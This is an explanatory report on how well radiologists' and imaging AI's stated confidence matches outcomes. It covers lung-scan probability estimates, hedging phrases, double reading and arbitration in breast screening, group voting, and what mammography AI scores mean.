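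Correcting the rules by reclassifying scans with a single moderate mismatch would have reduced the embolism rate among low- and very-low-probability patients with angiograms only slightly, from 15% to 13%. The revised rules also came from the same patients whose results had exposed the errors, so they needed testing on new patients. According to Radiopaedia's *Revised PIOPED criteria for diagnosis of pulmonary embolus*, later research confirmed that the revised rules were more accurate than the originals, and another set replaced them in 2012.

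For the 21 patients with one matched defect of limited size, the experts' estimates of the probability of embolism ranged from 3% to 15% and averaged 10%, but five of the patients (24%) had one. If the estimates were accurate, five or more cases would still occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the difference may mean nothing. But a radiologist can be well calibrated over hundreds of patients and still be wrong about one kind of scan, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

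The specialists suggested that experienced readers put a percentage in the report next to the category. A 5% risk and a 15% risk are both "low probability", but a referring doctor might treat those two patients differently.

### Did other readers do as well?

Sostman, Coleman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of revised criteria for ventilation-perfusion scintigraphy*, tested the percentages and the revised rules on 104 new patients. The percentages had an AUC of 0.836 and the revised rules 0.753. The readers applied the rules before they gave a percentage, so the result supports adding judgement to rules more than abandoning them.

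Hagen, Hartmann and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Observer Variability and Accuracy of Different Criteria*, found that readers' own probability estimates were about as accurate as formal criteria. Two experienced readers interpreted scans from 328 patients three times, at least four weeks apart, using a different method each time: the revised PIOPED rules, a simpler set called the Hull criteria, and their own estimate from 0% to 100%. The AUCs were all between 0.87 and 0.90. The readers agreed less on their own estimates (kappa 0.65) than on the Hull criteria (0.79). Even when their estimates were sorted into three groups (below 20%, 20% to 80% and above 80%), they fell in the same group for only 263 of the 328 patients.

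Hagen and colleagues point out that the 1994 result came from a consensus of readers. Individual readers in that study had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83 for their percentages and 0.68 to 0.76 for the revised rules. So consensus seems to have added a little, but the percentages outperformed the rules even without it.

Both studies judged accuracy by AUC, so neither repeated PIOPED's test of calibration.

### Certainty phrases on chest X-rays

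Most radiologists write phrases instead of percentages, which makes their calibration harder to measure. Wang and colleagues developed a method for measuring calibration from these phrases and applied it to 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital. Each pair had a chest X-ray report and a CT report on the same patient, from scans done within 12 hours of each other. The researchers treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, because CT shows more detail.

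The method gives each phrase a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. The spreads come from a survey of 142 radiologists, who disagreed about some phrases. For "possibly", 17.6% chose a probability of 10% to 25% and 16.9% chose 25% to 75%. A report that uses the phrase counts partly towards each probability that readers might take it to mean.

Suppose radiologists write "may represent" in 100 reports and "likely" in another 100, and the condition is present in 40 patients from the first group and 70 from the second. Suppose also that 20% of the survey's probabilities for "may represent" are above 60%, as are 80% of those for "likely". For stated probabilities above 60%, the observed share of patients with the condition is then (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70) / (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 100), or 64%. If the stated probabilities in that range average 80%, the radiologists look overconfident there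 by 16 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found that radiologists were generally underconfident with phrases of low certainty and overconfident with phrases of high certainty. The condition was present more often than "possibly" implied and less often than "likely" implied. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray. One radiologist often wrote "may" while another often wrote "likely", and two radiologists with similar calibration curves could have different overall errors.

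Part of the general pattern may come from the method, which spreads each phrase's meaning over a range of probabilities. Wang and colleagues illustrate "maybe" with a wide curve centred on 50%. If a radiologist writes "maybe" for every patient and half of them have the condition, the observed share is 50% at every point on that curve, so the radiologist looks underconfident at its low end and overconfident at its high end. The calibration error is about 0.19, even though the phrase's average meaning is exactly right. The contrast between atelectasis and infection is better evidence of a real problem, because spreading out a phrase's meaning doesn't change its average.

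#### How good was the truth?

A CT report is a weaker reference standard than an angiogram. CT radiologists hedge too, so the method converts each of their phrases into an outcome using the chance that the phrase means a probability above 50%. An evenly balanced "may represent" therefore counts as about half a case. CT can also reveal small areas of atelectasis that an X-ray can't show, so some of the apparent underconfidence about atelectasis may reflect the limits of X-rays rather than the radiologists' choice of words. Patients who have both scans within 12 hours are also probably not typical of everyone who has a chest X-ray.

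A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the conditions and phrases from the reports. On about 150 reports labelled by hand, it got 97% of the labels right for X-ray reports but only 91.2% for CT reports, which served as the ground truth. Both figures are probably a little high, because the researchers had used the same sample to refine the extraction.

#### Would the advice work?

Wang and colleagues also used the method to find changes in wording that would reduce calibration error. They calculated how much the error would change if a radiologist replaced one phrase with another, then chose the set of replacements that reduced it most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), they recommended "may" in place of "present" and "likely". For atelectasis, they recommended "may" in some reports that had called the condition absent. They worked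 out the replacements on half of the reports and tested them on the other half, where both the calibration error and the Brier score improved.

That test shows what would happen if a computer edited the reports. No radiologist has followed the advice in a trial, and someone told to write "may" more often might start using it for different patients. The edits also can't distinguish between patients whose reports originally used the same phrase. Taken too far, they would make reports less useful, and Wang and colleagues warn against changing every "present" to "maybe". According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, the team wants to study whether radiologists would accept such suggestions and can adjust their wording.

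### Confidence ratings that aren't probabilities

In other studies, readers rate their confidence without giving a probability. These ratings can still be useful if readers are less confident when they are wrong. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* distinguishes this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, from metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence. Readers could be overconfident about every case and still give lower ratings to the cases they get wrong.

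In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (Abufaraj, Al-Qalalweh and colleagues, 2026), three experienced radiologists graded prostate MRI scans from 102 men who also had biopsies, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Median confidence was 8.33 when the grading correctly predicted whether the man had cancer and 6.83 when it didn't. Confidence was lowest, at 6.67, for PI-RADS category 3, the middle of the grading scale.

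The confidence ratings may not have added much to the categories. Abufaraj and colleagues counted category 3 and above as a prediction of cancer. Applied to the three readers' averaged scores, this rule gave a positive result for all 60 cancers but also for 22 of the 42 men without cancer. The errors were therefore all false alarms, and many could have been category 3 cases, which a doctor would already know to treat as doubtful. Comparing right and wrong gradings within the same category would have been more informative. The study also left out 24 men, mainly because movement or technical faults had spoiled their scans, and a confidence rating might have been particularly useful in those cases.

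*Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors* comes closer to a calibration test, because its two radiologists used phrases that are assigned probabilities elsewhere. Reading MRI scans without contrast dye, they were right in 25 of the 26 cases they rated "consistent with" a diagnosis (96%) and 49 of the 74 they rated "equivocal/probably" (66%). The 96% fits the New York lexicon, in which "consistent with" means above 90%. When they also had contrast images, they used "consistent with" for 39% of cases, up from 26%, but their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% without contrast. Fewer cases had contrast images, so the groups aren't identical, but the extra images seem to have made the radiologists more confident without making them more accurate.

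Confidence ratings can also fail to distinguish correct readings from errors. In *AI calls the bluff*, one radiologist tried to tell benign breast lesions from triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Among lesions the radiologist called benign, mean confidence was 3.14 for correct calls and 3.27 for missed cancers. A colleague couldn't have used these ratings to find the missed cancers, although the difference is far too small to suggest that the radiologist was more confident when wrong.

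How well radiologists' confidence matches their accuracy may also affect how much they gain from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those with smaller confidence gaps improved more with AI.

### Why did the lung-scan experts do well?

The PIOPED readers had advantages over a radiologist writing an ordinary report. They answered one question about every patient, whether there was an embolism, and gave their answer as a number. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray may comment on half a dozen conditions, and Wang's team had to guess what each phrase meant before they could test it, which could account for some of the miscalibration they measured.

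PIOPED also had an unusually firm reference standard. Patients had angiography within 24 hours of the lung scan, and the analysis included only definite results. With a vaguer standard, such as a hedged CT report, even a perfectly calibrated reader would seem to make errors.

Averaging two readers' estimates must have removed some individual mistakes, though the 1994 results suggest the benefit was modest. Experience may have mattered more. The PIOPED specialists had read many lung scans, and they said they couldn't tell how well less experienced doctors would do with percentages. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Asking for a number probably helps, if only because it lets readers compare their estimates with the outcomes.

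Good calibration in PIOPED also doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Low-probability scans carried a much lower risk at the hospital that switched to three-way reporting, so a PIOPED expert who kept assigning them a probability of 10% or 15% there would have greatly overestimated the risk.

*Advanced Restriction Imaging and Reconstruction Technology for Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging (ART-Pro)* describes a trial protocol in which radiologists record a probability of clinically significant cancer for each patient. The researchers plan to draw ROC curves from these estimates for the patients who have a biopsy. The same records would also let them check calibration, which could provide a modern comparison.

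## What does a second reader add, and who settles disagreements?

The PIOPED researchers averaged the probabilities that two experts gave for each lung scan. Many breast screening programmes also use two readers, but they need a yes-or-no decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests, so they need a way to settle disagreements between the readers.

Double reading, in which two readers interpret the same examination, goes back to tuberculosis screening in the 1940s. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes how researchers compared four kinds of chest image and found that readers varied more than the image types did. The researchers recommended that at least two people read every film independently.

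### Forms of double reading

The second reader may be blinded to the first reader's decision or able to see it. Programmes and researchers then combine the two readings in several ways:

- Recall by either reader: one vote is enough.
- Consensus: the two readers discuss the case and try to agree.
- Arbitration: a third reader or a panel considers the disagreement and decides.
- Pseudo-arbitration: a third reader interprets the images without knowing what the others disagreed about, and that reading is the deciding vote.

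England's breast screening programme uses arbitration to settle disagreements between readers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues studied 46 English screening centres in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016). Of these, 13 used a single third reader to arbitrate and 33 used a group. Only 16 had systems that hid the first reader's decision. Many of the readers are radiographers with extra training, and in 2016 the programme allowed experienced radiographers to arbitrate too, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016).

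In Norway, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion). Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, explain that any score of 2 or more sends the case to a consensus discussion, with a third radiologist if the two can't agree. Dutch studies have covered both consensus and recall when either reader recommends it. European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration, but don't specify whether the readings should be independent.

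US federal rules don't require double reading. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues say professional societies and individual centres decide whether to use it, and that it is rare. A centre that wanted it would have to find the extra radiologist time itself. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee argue that more readers would probably benefit American patients and prevent false alarms.

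The false-alarm rate at each screening round is 9.3% for women in the United States and 3.3% for women in the United Kingdom. But the American figure is for yearly screening and the British one is for screening every three years, so double reading may explain only part of the gap.

### Why two readers aren't twice as good

Suppose two readers each find 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader flags her. If their errors are independent, both miss a given cancer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find 96%. Both correctly pass a healthy woman 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so 9.75% of healthy women are wrongly recalled.

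Two readers' errors are rarely independent, because a cancer that one reader misses is often hard for anyone to see. If the first reader finds 80% of cancers and the second finds only 40% of those the first missed, the pair finds 88% (80% + 0.4 × 20%). This can happen even if neither reader copies the other. For example, two-thirds of the cancers could be obvious to everyone, while each reader independently has a 40% chance of finding each of the others.

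The table adds a third reader, as good as the other two, who settles disagreements by pseudo-arbitration. For simplicity, it treats false alarms as independent throughout.

| Rule | Cancers found, independent errors | Cancers found, one-third hard to see | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Recall by either of two readers | 96% | 88% | 9.75% |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 90% | 78% | 0.7% |

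If readers' errors are independent, using a third reader to settle disagreements lets the programme find more cancers than a single reader would and recall far fewer healthy women. But when a third of the cancers are hard to see, the programme finds slightly fewer than a single reader would, because the third reader usually votes against recall when the cancer is one that most readers would miss. Real arbitrators should do better than this, because they know that a colleague saw something and can look at the same spot.

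The studies that Geijer and Geijer summarized give a rough idea of how much readers' misses overlap. The last column below is the gain from the second reader divided by the share of disease that a single reader missed.

| Task | One reader's sensitivity | Two readers, if errors were independent | Two readers, observed | Misses found by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 55% | 46% | 19% |
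| Lung nodules on CT | 54% | 79% | 67% | 28% |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 96% | 91% | 55% |

In all three studies the second reader helped, but much less than if the readers' errors had been independent. In the chest X-ray study, two radiologists who read the images together and agreed on an answer had a sensitivity of 37%, compared with 46% for independent readings. They also had fewer false positives, with a specificity of 92% compared with 87%.

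### Evidence from breast screening

*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Overall, double reading increased both cancer detection and recalls. With arbitration, it increased the odds of detecting cancer by 2% to 15% and reduced the odds of recall by 4% to 8% (95% confidence intervals). The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, so a programme can't assume it will get the average result. Older computer aids increased recalls with no significant gain in detection.

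A large English study found a similar pattern. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of routine records on 805,206 women.

| | Women | Share of those screened |
|---|---|---|
| Recall requested by the first reader | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Recall requested by either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The second reader alone flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected. Compared with acting on the first reader's decisions, the programme recalled 5,432 fewer women and seemed to find nearly 10% more cancers. The true gain in detection is probably smaller, because the 7,055 excludes any cancers that the first reader flagged but arbitration dismissed, which a single-reader programme would have found. Readers might also make different decisions if they knew nobody else would check the images.

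The extra cancers may also matter less than the others. They were smaller (14.2 mm on average versus 16.7 mm) and more often ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts (30.5% versus 22.0%). Early detection may have helped some of these women, but others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also adds false positives. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, found that the second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 detected cancer and 530 were false positives. About 13% of these extra recalls detected cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls.

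The choice of second reader matters too. Another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, examined pairs drawn from eight radiologists, who settled disagreements by consensus. Double reading raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two specialized breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 additional cancers.

#### Can a programme make readers' errors less alike?

The CO-OPS trial tried to keep both readers from being least attentive for the same women by changing the order in which they saw the cases. English readers examine mammograms in batches of about 35, and laboratory research suggested that their attention would fade as they went through a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore randomized batches covering 1,194,147 women, so that the second reader used either the same order as the first or the reverse.

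Reversing the order made almost no difference. When the two readers worked in opposite orders, they detected cancer in 0.88% of women and disagreed about 3.4%. When they worked in the same order, the figures were 0.87% and 3.5%.

The likely reason is that the expected lapse in attention didn't happen. Individual readers found cancers at the same rate throughout a batch, while their recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first case to 4.6% for the fortieth. The trial is strong evidence about reading order, but every woman in it was supposed to have two readers, so it didn't compare double with single reading.

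### Should the second reader see the first reader's answer?

A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may copy it. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the records of 1,119,191 women from the CO-OPS trial. When the first reader recommended recall, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. If copying explains the whole difference, about 2,200 women in the unblinded group did not get an arbitration that might have spared them further tests.

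Second readers seemed to copy the first reader only when the first reader had seen something suspicious. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious at a woman's first screen, the second reader recommended recall 2.3% of the time, whether or not they were blinded to the first reader's assessment.

After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women in the blinded group and 4.16% in the unblinded group, with almost the same sensitivity (82.4% and 82.6%). However, centres chose whether to blind their readers. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recommended fewer recalls when the second reader was blinded, so some of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves. Results were similar at six centres that used both methods, which makes a real effect of blinding more plausible.

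Blinding made a bigger difference in the Netherlands. Cooper and colleagues summarize a comparison in which either reader could have a woman recalled, and a follow-up in which a third reader retrospectively reviewed the disagreements.

| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, recall by either reader | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Recall rate, recall by either reader | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity, with a third reader | 76.0% | 72.7% |
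| Recall rate, with a third reader | 2.2% | 2.3% |

The Dutch result is hard to reconcile with the English one. When either reader can trigger a recall, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall doesn't change the outcome. Blinding can raise sensitivity only if unblinded readers tend to defer to a colleague who found nothing suspicious, and there is no sign of that in the English data. The two Dutch groups may also have differed in other ways.

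Blinding still seems the better default. It costs little, and without it nobody can tell whether two matching answers are two opinions or one.

### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement between two readers is a crude measure of uncertainty. Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women, and their counts show how informative it is. In the table, a positive score is 2 or more, and later cancers are those diagnosed within two years or at the next screen.

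| Radiologists' scores | Women | Cancer found after recall | Later cancer in women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 437,096 | – | 2,385 (0.5%) |
| One positive | 35,818 | 697 (1.9%) | 340 of 27,008 (1.3%) |
| Both positive | 14,204 | 2,327 (16.4%) | 54 of 3,234 (1.7%) |

Women with one positive score were much less likely to have cancer than women with two, but those with one still accounted for 23% of the cancers found at screening. This measure of disagreement is crude, partly because it treats scores of 1 and 2 the same as scores of 1 and 5.

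British audits found somewhat higher cancer rates than Norway did among cases where the two readers disagreed. The table compares Norway with two screening units, described in *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) and *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024).

| | Disagreements | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 25% | 697 | 1.9 |
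| Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire | 5,635 | 27% | 128 | 2.3 |
| Northern Ireland, one unit | 815 | 38% | 40 | 4.9 |

Cancers on which the two readers disagreed made up a smaller share of all detected cancers in Britain than in Norway. The share was 3.6% in Garnett's audit and 8.5% in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013). British readers decide whether to recall the patient, whereas in Norway a score of "probably benign" is enough to start a discussion, so the Norwegian figures include milder suspicions.

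#### How often do arbitrators dismiss a real cancer?

In Norway, consensus discussions dismissed 27,008 women whose two readers had disagreed, and 340 of these women were later diagnosed with cancer. If all 340 cancers were present at the time and one reader had spotted each of them, the discussions dismissed about a third of the cancers among women whose readers disagreed (340 of 1,037).

That is probably too pessimistic. At the rate for women with two negative scores, about 150 of the 27,008 would have had a later diagnosis anyway. Excluding them leaves about 190 dismissed cancers out of 890, or roughly one in five. Even this may be too high, because the later cancer was sometimes in a different place from the original finding, or in the other breast.

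Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, had a median diameter of 20 mm in women whose cases had been dismissed, compared with 11 mm for cancers found at screening after a disagreement. Some of the interval cancers had presumably grown since screening.

Recalling every woman after a disagreement would have caught some of these cancers earlier, but it would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 9.6%. Each additional cancer found would have required at least 79 extra recalls, or about 140 if only 190 cancers were there to find. The Dutch figures show the same trade-off. With blinded readers, adding a third reader cut recalls by a third but lowered sensitivity from 83.1% to 76.0%. As a compromise, Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening the dismissed women again after one year instead of two. This would treat a disagreement as a reason to look again soon, much like BI-RADS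 category 3.

#### Agreement can be wrong too

Most Norwegian interval cancers (735 of 911) occurred in women whose two radiologists had both given a negative score. Many of these tumours must have grown after the screen, but some were probably visible. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on the earlier mammogram in 20% to 25% of cases. At that rate, about 150 to 180 of the 735 cancers would have been visible in hindsight.

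If the readers' errors were independent, both readers would have missed far fewer cancers. Two equally good readers who each find a share *s* of cancers would then both find *s*² of them, and only one would find another 2*s*(1 − *s*). In the Norwegian data, both readers found 2,327 cancers and only one reader found another 697, which implies that *s* is about 87% and that both should have missed only about 50. The comparison is rough because hindsight makes old images look more suspicious, but it suggests that readers often miss the same cancers. Disagreement can therefore identify cases that divide radiologists, but not a cancer that nearly all of them would miss.

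### Double reading outside screening

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading in ordinary diagnostic work, where patients usually have symptoms. Rates of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. The studies varied too much in their patients and in what counted as significant for the reviewers to pool them.

Discrepancies were common on CT scans of injured patients, which contain many images and are often read under pressure. Three studies found them in 26% to 37% of first readings, but in one of them the second reading changed the care of just 2.3% of patients. Specialists who reviewed 1,081 emergency head CT scans found only four clinically significant errors.

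Second readings by specialists changed reports especially often. At one children's hospital, paediatric radiologists had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on referred patients. In many such studies, the specialist's opinion was also the reference standard, so the specialist was automatically counted as right. The children's hospital study had a better check for cases with a final diagnosis, and the second reading was more accurate in 90% of them.

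Geijer and Geijer conclude that hospitals might gain more from having specialists do the first reading and from reserving double reading for high-risk examinations. The time double reading takes supports their conclusion. Radiologists in Norway double read about a third of all examinations, and this took an estimated 20% to 25% of working hours in the departments concerned.

### Voting instead of discussion

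In a discussion, a senior or forceful colleague may sway the others. An alternative is to collect independent opinions and combine them by a fixed rule. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested this with 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. They drew random groups of radiologists and recalled a patient if the share of votes for recall reached a threshold. They set the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

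On average, a single radiologist identified 76.2% of cancers and wrongly recalled 33.6% of healthy women. With one threshold, groups of five found 86.1% of cancers with a similar false-positive rate. With another, they reduced the false-positive rate to 22.6% and found about as many cancers as a single radiologist. Groups also outperformed their best member on average, and most of the benefit came from the first nine readers.

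These were laboratory readings, with a false-positive rate several times higher than in English screening, so the gains might be smaller in a clinic. No programme could afford five readers for every mammogram. Wolf and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: two people read each case, and more readers vote only if the first two disagree. They couldn't compare voting with discussion, so it isn't clear that voting would work better than the arbitration that programmes already use.

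Wolf and colleagues also weighted votes by accuracy, giving a reader with accuracy *p* a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A reader who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, so the better reader outvotes three of the weaker ones but not four. Weighted voting did slightly better than equal voting, but it requires a record of each reader's accuracy.

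Without such weights, a group can do worse than its best member. If three independent readers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the programme would do better to rely on the best reader alone. A 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors and found that groups outperformed their best member only when the members had similar accuracy.

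Kurvers's team also tested a rule that adopts the answer of the most confident doctor. This is attractive for double reading because two readers who disagree can't form a majority. But it works only if doctors are more confident when they are right, and that varies. Blanchard and colleagues found in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024) that combining general practitioners' opinions with equal weight substantially improved on the average doctor. Confidence was associated with accuracy when the doctors diagnosed written cases, but not when they saw actors playing patients. A screening programme would need to check whether its own readers are more confident when they are right before letting the more confident one decide.

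## What does an imaging AI's score mean, and should it become a category?

A screening programme has to know what an AI's score means before it can compare the AI's confidence with a radiologist's. Many products display a score from 0 to 100, sometimes with a percent sign, but the score is rarely the patient's probability of disease.

### From pixels to a score

Most current imaging AI uses a neural network, which receives an image as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them on, so later layers can respond to larger patterns, such as the edge of a mass. The last layer produces a number called a logit, which can have any value, positive or negative.

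The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and 4 becomes 98%. A network that chooses between several answers, such as BI-RADS categories, produces a logit for each, and a similar function called the softmax converts them into percentages that add up to 100%. These functions make the output look like a probability, even if nobody has compared it with outcomes.

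Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability is 90% and 0.010 if it is 99%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. It then tends to be overconfident about new images, some of which it gets wrong.

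One test of calibration used everyday photographs sorted into 100 classes. The calibration error, measured on the answer each network rated most likely, was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for an older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Both networks are old and were never given medical scans, so we can infer little from these figures about the size of the error in a current mammography product.

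#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. Developers divide every logit by one number, the temperature (T), before converting it into a score. They choose the T that gives the smallest penalty on a separate set of labelled images.

| Logit | Original score | Score with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

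A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%. With a single disease score, this doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. In the photograph test, temperature scaling reduced the deeper network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A much more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, increased the error to 25.5% because it fitted the quirks of the small calibration set.

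Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too high for everyone, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged and, when the temperature is above 1, raises every score below 50%. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the logit, which multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed amount. If a network's scores are right when half the patients have cancer, subtracting 5.1 from each logit corrects them for a population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, so a score of 98% becomes 23%.

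Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for calibration come from the same distribution as the images the network later processes. A hospital can break that assumption by buying a new scanner.

### Ranks, percentages and bands

The table compares six mammography products, as their makers or independent researchers describe them.

| Product | Output for an examination or breast | What it represents |
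|---|---|---|
| ProFound AI | 0% to 100% | Probability of cancer if half of all women had it |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | 0% to 100% | "Likelihood" of cancer |
| Genius AI Detection 2.0 | 0 to 100 | Suspicion compared with known cancers |
| Transpara | 1 to 10, or three bands | Rank among mammograms, or bands set by specificity |
| MammoScreen 5 | 1 to 10 | Level of suspicion |
| Mia | Recall or no recall | A decision |

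ProFound AI comes closest to giving a probability, but for a hypothetical population. According to iCAD's *ProFound AI® DBT 3.1.(1-3) Software Labeling and User Manual* (2024), its scores assume a 50% prevalence of cancer and are "not intended to be the clinically used 'probability of malignancy'". The manual also gives the expected number of women with and without cancer in each score range, assuming 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The table below uses these figures for one type of Hologic scanner, and its middle column reweights them so that half the women have cancer.

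| Score shown | Share with cancer at 50% prevalence | Share with cancer in screening |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30–39% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 50–59% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 70–79% | 83% | 2.8% |
| 80–89% | 97% | 16% |
| 90–100% | 90% | 5% |

The scores are fairly well calibrated for the population they assume. In screening, though, a woman with a score above 90% has a risk of about 5%. The drop in risk between the last two rows probably isn't real, and may just reflect the small number of examinations in those ranges. According to the manual, a case score of 80% means that 80% of similar cases in the company's database are malignant. A doctor who remembered that sentence but forgot the warning could badly overestimate a patient's risk.

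Lunit's percentages seem to have a similar problem. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, describes the output as a malignancy risk score for each breast, with marks on the image for scores of 10% or more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance summary for Lunit (FDA (2026)) gives a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 81.5% at that threshold. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, those rates imply that only 2.6% of flagged women have cancer. If the scores were calibrated for screening, the figure would be at least 10%, because every flagged score is at least that high. Part of the reason may be that more than 30% of the training data was positive for cancer, according to Lunit (2026). The FDA summary reports discrimination, sensitivity and specificity, but no calibration result.

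Hologic is more explicit about what its scores mean. In *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD*, Kshirsagar and Smith (2024), two Hologic employees, write that the scores are not probabilities of malignancy. The software scores each lesion by comparing it with known cancers, and the highest lesion score becomes the case score. They estimate that in US screening, about 1 in 2,800 women with a score of 0 has cancer, compared with 1 in 27 with a score of 76 to 100. The highest-scoring group therefore has about the same cancer rate as the average positive mammogram in the BCSC's records. Kshirsagar and Smith extrapolated their figures from a test database, but a table converting scores to cancer rates is more useful to a radiologist than the raw score.

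Transpara's ten-point score is a rank. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* explains that Transpara's makers set the scale so that each score covers about 10% of normal examinations. Among 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, about 99 healthy women would score 10. Even if all six women with cancer also scored 10, only about 6% of the women with that score would have cancer.

A newer version can instead show "low", "intermediate" or "elevated" risk. Its summary (FDA, 2024) gives a specificity of 97% for "elevated" and a sensitivity of 80.8% on two-dimensional mammograms, which implies a cancer rate of about 14% among "elevated" results in screening. For the "low" band, ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Detection* page gives a negative predictive value of 99.97%, or 3 cancers per 10,000 women. That band works much like a BI-RADS category because it has a stated risk that others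 can check.

Less information is available about the other two products' scores. MammoScreen gives the whole examination the score of its most suspicious finding, and its FDA summary doesn't list a probability for any of the ten levels. When a Birmingham screening service evaluated Mia, it gave only a recommendation to recall or not to recall, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology* (2024).

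Even one company's percentages can mean different things. iCAD also developed software that predicts whether a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the near future. *From pixels to pathology* reports that this software classes a score above 0.60 on its percentage scale as high risk. The same number would be in the lowest range on the detection scale. (DeepHealth now owns iCAD's AI products, according to DenseBreast-info's *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).)

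### The same score on another scanner

Scores also change with the equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the two-dimensional version of ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They chose thresholds that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all scanners together and then for each scanner.

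| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Best threshold for that scanner | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged with one threshold (23) for all | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |

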